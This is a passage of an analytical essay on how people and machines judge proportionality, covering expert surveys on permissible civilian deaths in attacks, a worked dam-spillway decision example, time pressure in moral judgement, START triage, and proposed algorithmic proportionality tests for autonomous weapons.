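The experts did better on sensitivity to the target's value. On average, the academics and officers permitted more deaths for the more valuable target, while the public didn't. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, but their sensitivity showed when the researchers compared each respondent's two answers.

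To test for bias, the researchers varied details that shouldn't matter. Some respondents read an estimate of 30 civilian deaths before answering, some saw the airbase first, and some read about an attack that had already happened. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, explain that whether the attack has already happened shouldn't matter because investigators must judge it only on the information available when the commander decided. Statman and colleagues conclude that the academics were as open to bias as the public, while the officers showed no significant bias. But the evidence against the academics is thin, because their clearest bias in the report's regression table, an effect of the order of the targets, is significant only at the 10% level.

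Nationality had a much stronger effect. American academics and officers permitted more deaths than those from other countries, and they also disagreed more among themselves. The researchers suggest that this is partly due to psychic numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow. They proposed a lenient standard of agreement, that the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles should be no larger than the median. No group met it. The non-American academics came closest, with a gap of 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times.

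### Where the experts' differences lie

An earlier experiment suggests how such differences arise. In 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics to judge a plan for a targeted killing, a military strike on particular people suspected of terrorism. Each respondent read one of sixteen versions, which combined four goals with four levels of harm to rights. For example, the goal might be to punish a past attack or prevent a future one, and the targets might be in a car in a crowded part of Gaza or on a motorcycle outside the city.

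The legal doctrine doesn't specify a correct weight, so the researchers used a test much like Sartor's requirement of consistency. Approval should never fall when the goal becomes more important or the harm to rights becomes smaller. Overall, the experts passed this test. Their approval rose by 20 percentage points when the goal was prevention instead of punishment, and by about 24 points when the car was outside the city.

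But telling respondents that the attack to be prevented was likely to be severe made no measurable difference. This is odd, because they were judging whether the benefit was large enough to justify the harm. The researchers suggest that the wording or the small number of people who read each version may explain the result.

Political views made a large difference. In an average case, the chance of judging the plan proportionate was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for centrists and 52.1% for doves. Yet hawks and doves adjusted their answers to the facts by similar amounts. The results also fitted a model in which the importance of the goal and the harm to rights each contribute separately to a single score. In terms of Hurka's formula, respondents seem to have given the facts similar weights but set different limits. This reading is tentative because, with only about twenty people for each version,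 the experiment could have missed moderate differences in the weights.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* classes political views as legally irrelevant. That seems right for a lawyer who approves of a strike because she likes the government that ordered it. But if the law leaves the limit open, respondents have to supply their own, and a dove may be a dove partly because of how much risk to bystanders he finds tolerable. When the researchers used a more structured procedure, counting a plan as proportionate only if it passed all four steps of the constitutional test, approval was much lower, but the influence of politics was no weaker.

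Wording may have little effect on how judges assess proportionality. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) gave differently framed versions of legal cases to administrative judges, law students and other students. The framing hardly affected the judges' proportionality analysis, although other behavioural effects did influence them in unrelated decisions. Judges aren't immune to framing in general, though. An article in Reason describes experiments in which judges treated a contract mistake that cost the seller money differently from one that cost the buyer the same amount. Judges can also disagree with each other even when wording doesn't affect their answers.

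### Is there a right number?

Some of the disagreement about the headquarters may be about facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar whose response appears in the Hebrew report, notes that respondents may have had different estimates of the military advantage, which the scenario described as considerable without giving a figure. Suppose one academic permits 50 deaths and another permits 500. The first might expect the attack to save 100 people and the second 1,000, with both accepting one civilian death for every two lives saved. Or both might expect it to save 1,000, but the first accepts one death for every 20 lives saved and the second accepts one for every two. Either explanation would fit the experiment's results.

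Kremnitzer recommends that planners express military advantage, wherever they can, in lives saved on both sides of the war. An experiment that expressed it this way would show how much of the spread came from the weights. Much of the spread would probably remain, because philosophers disagree widely even about cases in which every number is fixed.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing element as a coefficient by which one would multiply a target's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The law doesn't supply it either. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* explains that no overall ratio of civilian to combatant deaths makes a campaign lawful or unlawful. Heavy civilian losses may be lawful if the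 military gain is critical, and even minor losses may be unlawful.

According to Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman, experts agree when the civilian harm is very small or very large compared with the military value. This agreement would be hard to explain if no answer could be wrong, so experts' disagreement over other cases doesn't show that every number is as good as any other.

A range of acceptable limits would explain the disagreement better. If 50 deaths and 125 deaths are both defensible limits for the headquarters, two experts who name them needn't think each other mistaken. Each person in the experiment gave only one number, so the results couldn't show whether they would also accept others. Researchers could instead ask for the largest number that is clearly acceptable and the smallest that is clearly excessive. One expert might answer 20 and 200, and another 40 and 500. They would agree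 that 20 deaths are acceptable and 500 excessive, and both would regard the numbers between 40 and 200 as open to dispute.

Some of the respondents probably made mistakes as well. American and Israeli officers learn the same requirement, and the countries in the scenarios were fictional, so an officer's nationality doesn't justify permitting more deaths. But even if the experts had agreed, they could still have been wrong, as Statman and colleagues acknowledge.

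A range of acceptable answers, combined with some error, fits the evidence best. But if the range runs from 50 to 500, how well the people living near the headquarters are protected depends heavily on which officer is on duty. A government could reduce that dependence by setting a number within the range, much as it sets a speed limit without believing that 50 kilometres an hour is the only correct one. Training a machine on the experts' answers would also produce a number, but somebody would still have to decide whose answers to use.

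During the Gaza war of 2008–2009, Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit proposed setting the limit by imagining that the civilians at risk are one's own. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* explains that a commander would then accept only as much expected harm to enemy civilians as he would if they were citizens of his own state. Kremnitzer suggests a similar exercise, in which planners ask what losses among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy attacked a comparable target. Either exercise would expose a commander who gives foreigners less weight. But two commanders who each give everyone equal weight could still reach different numbers.

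### Judging the commander or the process

Members of the research team later moved away from the search for a number. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person instead of from rules or totals. For an attack, this would mean considering whether the commander took the civilians' lives seriously, was honest about the value of the target and had the courage to accept some risk to his own troops. It is sensible to look for these qualities in an officer, but they don't tell a commander who has them what to do when an equally conscientious deputy disagrees with him.

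Amichai Cohen, a scholar of international law who also responds to the experiment in the Hebrew report, would regulate the process of planning, deciding on and reviewing attacks. He thinks the drafters of the rule left "excessive" vague on purpose, and that the rule mainly imposes a duty of care. Commanders would have to gather all the intelligence a reasonable commander would, plan the attack to minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians unless a warning would defeat the operation. As far as urgency allows, whoever in the force knows most about the likely effects on civilians would make the decision. After any attack that harmed civilians, the force would have to investigate independently. Cohen adds that he knows of no conviction for excessive harm alone. In the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaching proportionality, he says, the attackers had also failed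 to take precautions.

An investigator can check most of these duties without knowing the coefficient. But they mainly serve necessity, because they reduce the harm done in reaching a given end. A commander who has carried them all out may still expect 125 civilians to die, and must decide whether attacking the headquarters justifies those deaths.

For such cases, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest holding fire when in doubt, though perhaps not in a war that threatens a state's existence, where restraint could be too dangerous. They also think courts should rarely convict anyone for breaching proportionality, because judges would have no reliable limit to apply. Cohen's duties could still reduce the number of doubtful cases, because more intelligence might show that the neighbourhood is almost empty or that the general staff has moved. But gathering intelligence takes time, and in the scenarios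 the attacker had to decide that day.

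## How long to wait: deciding before the facts are in

The dam operator has a smaller version of the commander's problem. Suppose a camera at the campsite could show her whether the eight campers are there, but the picture takes a while to arrive and the dam might fail first.

The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if one learns a fact before choosing. Leave the delay aside for a moment. Without the camera, the operator minimises expected deaths by opening the spillway, at a cost of one. With it, she can act differently in two cases:

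- The campsite is empty (75%). She opens the spillway and nobody dies.
- The campers are there (25%). Opening would kill four of them on average (8 × 0.5), while leaving the spillway shut costs two expected deaths in the village (0.05 × 40). She leaves it shut.

With the picture, expected deaths fall to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so looking first prevents half a death on average. The picture helps only because it might change what she does. If the flood were shallower and each camper had only a 10% chance of dying, opening the spillway onto the occupied campsite would cause 0.8 expected deaths, which is still fewer than two. She would then open it whatever the picture showed, so looking first would have no value.

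Now add the delay. Let *d* be the chance that the dam fails before the picture arrives, which is part of the original 5%, and assume that the campers' plans have nothing to do with the state of the dam. Waiting can then cost lives in two ways:

- The dam fails during the wait, which contributes 40*d* expected deaths.
- The dam holds, the picture shows campers, and she leaves the spillway shut. The chance of a later failure is 0.05 − *d*, so this contributes 0.25 × 40 × (0.05 − *d*) = 0.5 − 10*d*.

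The total for waiting is 40*d* + 0.5 − 10*d* = 0.5 + 30*d*. The total for opening at once is 1, so waiting is better only if *d* is below one sixtieth, or about 1.7%. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over ten hours, she can wait up to three hours and twenty minutes. If a flood crest concentrates the whole risk in the next hour, she can wait up to twenty minutes.

A worse camera justifies only a shorter wait. If it misses the campers one time in five, she will sometimes open the spillway onto people she believes aren't there. The expected harm from waiting rises to 0.6 + 32*d*, so the limit on *d* drops to 1.25%.

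She needs a figure for *d*, which may be no better than a guess. Waiting leads to 0.8 expected deaths if *d* is 1% and 1.4 if it is 3%. She also needs to have settled the weights. Opening at once counts as *w*, the weight she gives to a death she causes, but waiting for a reliable picture still counts as 0.5 + 30*d*, because she never floods the campers. With *w* at 1.5, the limit on *d* doubles to about 3.3%. With *w* at 2 or more, she has no reason to open the spillway without looking, so she loses nothing by waiting for the camera. Two operators who disagree about the weights will therefore disagree about how long to wait.

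### Deciding how long to decide

Doing the calculations takes time too. Suppose the operator thinks *d* is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Waiting for the picture would then lead to 1.1 expected deaths, and opening the spillway now would lead to 1, so she should open it. An engineer could tell her which figure is right. If it's 1%, she would wait, with 0.8 expected deaths, and if it's 3%, she would open the spillway, with 1. The average is 0.9, so the engineer's answer would reduce expected deaths by 0.1. It's worth phoning him only if the chance that the dam fails during the call is below about 0.3%. She would have to estimate that chance as well, and deciding how carefully to do so could take more time.

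This regress has no natural end, although in this example the stakes shrink at each step, from 0.5 deaths to 0.1. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a stopping rule around 1990 as part of a theory they called rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the loss the computing causes. When no further computation has positive value, one should stop and act on the best option found so far.

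The rule can cover gathering evidence as well as thinking. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate software through a graphical interface. It treats reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results as activities that add delay and are worthwhile only if their contribution to the task justifies that delay.

Taken literally, though, the rule doesn't stop the regress, because calculating the exact value of a computation is itself a computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes two ways round this. One is "anytime" algorithms, which produce a rough answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run. The other is a method of Russell and Wefald's for doing part of the metareasoning beforehand, so that a system can quickly estimate how another step of thought would affect its choice. They also proposed a different standard of success, bounded optimality.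 An agent meets it if no other program its hardware can run would do better overall in the circumstances it faces, though its program may sometimes stop thinking too early.

At the dam, somebody could do the calculation in the dry season and put up a notice telling the operator to check the camera first if the water is below the red mark, and to open the spillway at once if it is above. The operator could follow this in seconds. Whoever wrote the notice would still have to decide how much thought to give it, but nobody downstream would be in danger during that time.

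### Which moral problems are hard to compute

The operator's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so a faster computer would hardly help. Other moral calculations grow so quickly that no computer could finish them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, sorts moral problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with their size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square, and intractable if it doubles with every added item.

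Suppose the operator has ten possible measures, such as sirens, phone calls, boats and partial openings, and can tell how well any plan would turn out. She has to assess ten plans to find the best single measure, but 1,023 to find the best combination, because measures can help or hinder one another. If the order matters too, there are nearly ten million plans. With twenty measures, a computer that assessed a billion ordered plans a second would need about 210 years to assess them all.

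She can't really foresee how each plan would turn out, and the problems get harder once she has to work with probabilities and partial information. Stenseke collects results on several of these:

| Problem | Example at the dam | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Infer exact probabilities from many linked causes | How rain, cracks and a jammed gate affect the risk of failure | NP-hard |
| Approximate those probabilities | The same, within a set error | NP-hard |
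| Plan when to look and when to act over a fixed period | When to check the camera, phone the engineer or open the gate | PSPACE-complete |
| Make the same plan with no end date | Running the dam indefinitely | Undecidable |
| Divide attention among more changing sites than one can watch | One camera for five campsites | PSPACE-hard, even to approximate |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. PSPACE-hard problems are probably harder still, and no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem. The operator's waiting problem, in its general form, is the PSPACE-complete problem in the table. So working out the best moment to stop gathering information can be harder than making the decision that needs it.

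These results concern the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. If each cause affects only the next one in a chain, exact probabilities are quick to compute. Approximation is also quick when none of the conditional probabilities is close to zero, but that is little help with rare disasters. The operator could also consider only one or two of the ten measures at a time, which leaves 55 combinations. But the best plan might need three measures, and Stenseke warns that a model simple enough to compute may get the causes wrong.

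Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if a perfect machine would have to find the best act in every possible situation, but a proportionality judgement doesn't require finding the best act. The operator has to search through alternatives only when judging necessity. To judge proportionality, she still has to predict the harm, which can itself be difficult.

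Rules of conduct can avoid much of the computation. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to check whether a plan of action is permissible. For some rules about the acts themselves, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. For utilitarianism, which judges the plan by its outcome, the check is PSPACE-complete, and it is also hard for principles about avoiding harm. But a machine that follows rules has to recognise the situation correctly, and somebody must have worked out the right response beforehand.

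### What hurry does to people's judgement

People under pressure often answer within seconds, and psychologists have tested whether they would answer differently with more time. Most of the experiments use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people have a quick emotional aversion to the killing and need slower, controlled thought to overcome it. If he is right, people in a hurry should approve of fewer such killings.

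Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested whether the time people have to answer affects their moral judgements. In the first experiment, 67 psychology students at the University of Basel read ten dilemmas, taking about 27 seconds over each, and then said whether the proposed act was morally right. One group had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In three dilemmas where someone uses physical force on a victim as a means of saving others, such as throwing a passenger out of a lifeboat, 52% of the hurried group's answers were "no", against 31% of the other group's. The second experiment, with 80 students, had no time limit, but one group was told to answer quickly and the other to take as long as they liked. This time 50% of the quick group's answers were "no", against 32% of the other group's.

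Time made no significant difference when the death was a side effect or when the harm involved no physical force. This matters for proportionality because the campers and most civilian victims of lawful attacks would die as a side effect. But each student saw only two dilemmas with physical force and a side-effect death, so the experiment was a weak test of such cases.

Slow conscious thought may not have caused the change in answers, either. Suter and Hertwig distracted another group for three minutes and then asked for a quick reaction. Only 31% of this group's answers to the physical-force dilemmas were "no", the same as among students who had deliberated for three minutes.

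A much larger experiment found no overall effect of time pressure. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, put four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least 35 seconds. The hurried group approved of the killing slightly more often. In the footbridge dilemma, which involves pushing a large stranger in front of a trolley, the gap was ten percentage points. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, also found more approval under time pressure among 119 female Japanese undergraduates. Approval dropped further, to 37.0%, after a group discussion.

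| Experiment | Approved when hurried | Approved with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, force as a means, time limit | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, force as a means, instructions only | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, all four dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues, trolley | 52.9% | 43.7% |

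The large experiment doesn't exactly repeat the small one. Its 35 seconds apparently included reading the dilemma, so someone in the delayed group might have had only a few seconds of enforced reflection, compared with three minutes in Basel. Tinghög and colleagues used a separate puzzle about jellybeans, with a seven-second limit, to show that time pressure made people more intuitive, but that isn't good evidence about what a 35-second limit does to moral judgement. Still, the size of the sample makes a strong general effect of hurry hard to believe, and the footbridge result is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

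Another explanation for the hurried refusals, which Cummins and Cummins point out in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, is that people may simply say "no" when they run out of time. In the usual dilemmas, "no" also means doing nothing and refusing to kill, so the answer can't show which of the three the person had in mind.

In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 people in China everyday choices between helping someone in danger and finishing an important task of their own. Participants given 3 or 1.9 seconds to decide chose to help more often than those with no time limit. But they were weighing their own interests against someone else's, not harms to different strangers.

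In most of these experiments, participants also knew from the story what each act would do. They had more time to think, but could not check a camera or phone anyone for new information. For a commander or the dam operator, much of the value of waiting comes from learning new facts, and these experiments did not test that benefit.

### Rules written before the emergency

If judgement under pressure is unpredictable, it may help to judge earlier. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is settled before or after people act. A lawmaker who sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour decides beforehand what drivers may do. If the law only requires a safe speed, a court decides afterwards what that meant on a particular road. The word "excessive" in the law of war is a standard, although an armed force can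 add a rule by setting a threshold for civilian deaths before an attack.

Kaplow separates this from the question of detail, since a rule can be as complicated as its author likes. His later entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), concentrates on the effort and expense of obtaining information. Writing a good rule takes work only once, whereas everyone who has to follow a standard must work out what it requires in their own case. The drawback is that a rule will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should.

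Mass-casualty triage is an extreme example. After a train crash or an explosion, there may be far more injured people than the first ambulance crews can treat, so someone has to sort them. START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a procedure that a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced in 1983. It goes as follows:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to go to a collection point. They get green tags, for minor injuries.
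2. Check whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, open the airway. Anyone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, and anyone who starts again gets a red one, for immediate treatment.
3. Count the breaths of those who were already breathing. More than 30 a minute means red.
4. Check the circulation. A missing pulse at the wrist means red. Some versions instead press a fingernail and see whether its colour returns within two seconds.
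5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Anyone who can't follow it gets a red tag.
6. Everyone else gets a yellow tag, for treatment that can wait.

A responder can do this for one person in about a minute, partly because the tag doesn't depend on anyone else. Partial aggregation needed a complete list of the harms on each side, but START doesn't use the number of people hurt. It also ignores the diagnosis, the patient's age, the distance to hospital and the number of free operating theatres. Someone who caused the crash gets the same tag as anyone else with the same signs. START also doesn't rank the people with red tags against one another.

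START still contains a judgement about harms to different people, most visibly in the black tag. If someone who isn't breathing were the only casualty, an ambulance crew would try to resuscitate them. Under START, the crew moves on, because several others could die during the minutes spent on one person with little chance. START's designers made that choice in advance so that a paramedic wouldn't have to make it for each casualty.

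*METASTART* (2021) calls START the most popular disaster triage system in the world but says its accuracy is not well known. Measurements of its accuracy vary widely. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a review of 13 articles, includes an American study of 100 injured patients by Bhalla and colleagues. START tagged 12% of them as more urgent than they were (over-triage) and 33% as less urgent (under-triage). It identified only 13.8% of the patients who belonged in the red group.

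After a real train crash, START gave a red tag to every victim who needed one but also gave many people too urgent a tag, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. The 95% confidence interval for that perfect score runs from 16% to 100%, as it would with only two such victims. *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics* reports a trial with dummies in which crews using a new algorithm sorted 83.9% of cases correctly and identified 87.4% of the red cases. These figures are close to the 84.8% and 88.2% that the paper lists for a modified START. Dummies probably make the task easier, since somebody has chosen their symptoms.

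The designer of a triage procedure can miss fewer urgent patients by accepting more false alarms. *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents* compares START with a newer procedure, using patient cards. The newer one caught 99.2% of the urgent cases, against 91.7% for START, but it correctly cleared only 65.7% of the others, against 77.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid missing an urgent patient, and on how many surgeons are available.

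### When a crude rule beats a careful judgement

Suppose one medic reaches thirty casualties. Ten of them will die unless she finds them within an hour, and everyone she finds in time survives. A full examination never misses an urgent case but takes six minutes, so she can examine only ten people in the hour, and on average 3.3 of them will be urgent. START takes a minute per person, so she can see all thirty in half an hour. If she catches 88.2% of the urgent cases, the figure for the modified START, she finds nearly nine of the ten.

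START's advantage comes from reaching people sooner, and it can disappear. If START caught only 13.8% of urgent cases, as in Bhalla's study, she would find between one and two urgent cases and should examine people properly instead. The two methods find equally many when START catches a third. With only five casualties, she could examine them all in half an hour, and using START would only add mistakes.

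A rule also fails when the signs don't mean what its writers assumed. A healthy baby may breathe more than 30 times a minute, so the breathing test would give almost any baby a red tag. Someone who has inhaled a toxic gas may walk to the collection point and collapse there an hour later. A separate rule for children helps with the first problem, and checking everyone again helps with the second. A program trained on past cases, perhaps even a language model, might take account of more signs than a paramedic can, but somebody would still have to check each patient for them.

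The notice at the dam has the same weakness. Its author assumed that there would be at most eight campers. During a festival there might be eighty, and opening the spillway would then kill forty people on average to save two. An operator who has seen the festival posters should ignore the notice. But if she may ignore it whenever a case seems unusual, she has to decide each time whether the case is unusual, which takes the time the notice was meant to save. Its author could list exceptions, but only those he thinks of beforehand.

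## Rules for attacks: machine tests of civilian harm against military advantage

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Whoever programs it, like the person who wrote the notice at the dam, has to write instructions for situations that nobody has seen yet, including how to spare civilians in them. Decision-support software only supplies an estimate or a recommendation, and an officer decides whether to attack.

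Zając (2023) divides the proportionality test for an attack into three steps: estimate the incidental harm, assess the military advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people, or a person and a machine, can carry out different steps. Generals already work this way when they rely on an analyst's casualty estimate. A computer might therefore be good at one step and useless at another.

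### Estimating the harm

Software already does much of the first step, estimating civilian harm. Zając describes this calculation as physics, such as working out whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would bring down an inhabited building nearby. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes a common method with five levels of analysis, which uses past observations and computer models and can produce an expected number of casualties.

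Zając thinks software could match human analysts at this, or do much better, but he gives no error rates, and armed forces keep many details of their methods secret. Predicting the blast is probably easier than estimating how many people are in the building. Suppose twelve people live there, half are usually out at the time of the attack, and the bomb would kill everyone inside. The estimate is six deaths. If ten displaced people are also sheltering in the basement, the true figure is sixteen, and a better model of the blast wouldn't correct the error.

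Checks on the ground suggest that official figures for civilian deaths can be badly wrong. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the US-led coalition acknowledged. Both counts were made after the strikes, so comparing them doesn't measure the error in the forecasts, but a force can't correct its forecasts if it doesn't find out whom it has killed.

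Indirect harm is harder to estimate. Zając imagines a strike on a bridge that also damages the power plant next to it and leaves a city without electricity for a few days. Some people die of treatable illnesses because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He counts these deaths in full. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also includes all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however far from the attack or long after it the harm occurs.

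Power plants and hospitals rarely move, so Zając would have military staff load their locations into the weapon's memory. Programmers could then forbid any attack that would damage them, or add a large number of deaths to the estimate for such an attack. But a power plant's location isn't enough to work out how many people would die without it. Suppose a hospital has ten patients on ventilators who will die if its generators fail. The expected number of deaths is one if the generators have a 90% chance of lasting through the power cut, and four if the chance is 60%. The attacker is unlikely to know how much fuel the hospital has. A complete ban avoids the guesswork, but it would also forbid a strike that stopped a rocket attack and cut the power for only ten minutes.

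### Valuing the target

Military advantage is much harder to compute. Zając notes that commanders can often estimate how many people an attack will kill, but rarely how many it will save. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I limits military advantage to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces. These gains can be counted, but their value depends on the commander's plans. A tank that blocks the main road of a planned offensive matters a great deal, but it would matter no more than any other tank if the commander had planned to use a different road.

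Some lawyers conclude that military advantage depends on the commander's own state of mind. Zając accepts that it depends on the commander's plan, but argues that the commander can misjudge the advantage. If an officer overvalues a useless position or outdated equipment, his mistake doesn't make the civilian deaths proportionate. An officer's rank also affects what he can know. A soldier facing a tank knows that it might kill him, while a general knows whether destroying it would help the offensive.

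Zając mentions a possible program that would rate military decisions as a chess engine rates moves, but he considers it distant and perhaps undesirable. Such a program would also be hard to check. Investigators can, in principle, count the dead after an attack, but nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the attack, so there is no known error rate for estimates of military advantage.

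### Judging the excess

The third step is simple when both sides of the comparison are counted in lives. Zając discusses a real case in which an American captain was under fire with two wounded men. After other attempts to drive the people out of a building had failed, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside. The mother and child both died. If the two wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's rough rate of one soldier to one enemy civilian makes the attack acceptable. By the same rate, the captain would have had to hold his fire if two mothers with two children each had been inside. A computer could apply this rate, but for most attacks there is no count of the lives they will save.

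The military lawyer J. D. Wright instead rates harm and advantage each as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives a grid of nine squares. Marginal harm is proportionate to a substantial advantage, and substantial harm is excessive for a marginal one. When harm and advantage fall in the same category, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając objects that the grid only moves the vagueness, because officers will argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

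The roboticist Ronald Arkin used a larger grid, five categories by four, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The book contains the best-known early design for a machine that would apply the law of war. The design's central part, which Arkin called an "ethical governor", checks each attack proposed by the robot's software against stored prohibitions and the robot's orders. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and ways of using them for one that would destroy the target with acceptable civilian harm, and blocks the attack if there isn't one. People have to supply the importance of the target and the amount of harm it can justify, so the governor enforces their judgement about how much harm is excessive. Zając thinks Arkin's grid has the same problem as Wright's.

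### A ratio for every attack

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, replace the grid with a fraction. They present a design on paper and make no claims about how feasible it would be to build. Let *IH* be the incidental harm expected from an attack and *MA* the military advantage. The attack is proportionate if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

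where *p* is the most harm allowed for each unit of advantage. The system would work as follows:

1. List the attacks that are possible in the situation.
2. Predict the results of each attack and their probabilities.
3. Score each result for harm and advantage, using a function trained on numbers that people gave to other results.
4. Use the probabilities to calculate the expected harm and advantage of each attack.
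5. Test each attack against weapons treaties, the commander's minimum for military advantage, and the limit *p*. Two further tests look for the least harmful option.
6. Rank the attacks that pass every test by military advantage.

The first four steps can use neural networks that nobody fully understands, but the legal tests are explicit. This is a merit of the design because an investigator can see which test an attack failed, though they would still have to trust the scores for harm and advantage.

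The main test for the least harmful option selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Attack | Harm | Advantage | Harm / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Supply depot | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Empty shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is 0.3, all three attacks are proportionate. The attack on the shed has the lowest ratio, because an attack that harms no civilians scores zero however little it achieves. The commander's minimum is meant to exclude such attacks, and a minimum of 5 would exclude this one. But the system applies each test to the full list of attacks, and an attack has to pass every test. Only the attack on the shed passes the ratio test, and it fails the minimum, so the system would be left with no attack. A programmer could fix this by removing the attacks that fail the other tests before comparing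 ratios.

Without the shed, the system selects the headquarters, although attacking the depot would do only a fifth as much harm. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio here because commanders have to take only feasible precautions, and may reject one that would lose them too much of the advantage. But a commander who needs only the depot destroyed shouldn't have to attack the headquarters just because it offers more advantage per unit of harm. Under Article 57(3) of the Protocol, a commander who can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The model has a separate test for this rule, but the printed version presumably contains a mistake, because it selects the second of two attacks whenever their advantages differ, so the result depends on their order.

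A better rule would be to decide first how much advantage is needed, discard the attacks that offer less, and choose the least harmful of the rest. If the commander needs an advantage of 10, this rule selects the depot. If she needs 50, it selects the headquarters. The limit *p* would remain a separate test, which keeps necessity and proportionality apart.

### Where the numbers come from

The model doesn't set *p*. A lawyer couldn't look it up either, because its meaning depends on the scales for harm and advantage. If the people who rate advantage doubled all their scores, the same *p* would allow twice as much harm. Someone therefore has to choose *p* together with the scales. The raters may also disagree about the advantage as widely as the experts disagreed about how many deaths the headquarters could justify.

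Dividing one rating by another also makes sense only if zero on each scale means no harm or no advantage, and a score of 10 means twice as much as a score of 5. People's ratings often lack these properties. Suppose people rate one attack 1 for harm and 4 for advantage, and another attack 3 and 10. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.25 and 0.30, so the first attack rates better. If both scales had started two points higher, the ratings would have been 3 and 6 for the first attack and 5 and 12 for the second. The ratios would then be 0.50 and 0.42, and the second attack would rate better.

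A fixed *p* also sets no upper limit on harm. If it allows one death for an advantage of 10, it allows 1,000 deaths for an advantage of 10,000. The ICRC's 1987 commentary suggests that very extensive civilian losses can never be justified. Other lawyers, including Yoram Dinstein, consider this a misreading because the Protocol prohibits excessive harm rather than extensive harm. A programmer who sided with the ICRC would have to add a separate maximum.

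Zurek also worked on another model from 2022, which Vestner summarises. It divides military advantage into parts, such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities, lower enemy morale and the protection of civilians, and gives each value a numerical weight. Harm is excessive if the score for protecting civilian lives and property is lower than the score for military advantage. This seems to do without *p*, but the weights do the same work. In a simple version, with a weight of *a* for harm and *b* for advantage, an attack would pass if

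*a* × *IH* ≤ *b* × *MA*

which is the same as requiring *IH* / *MA* to be no more than *b* / *a*. Someone still has to choose how much harm an advantage can justify. The list of parts is also open to dispute. Lower morale, for instance, doesn't obviously fit the 1987 commentary's limit to ground gained and forces weakened.

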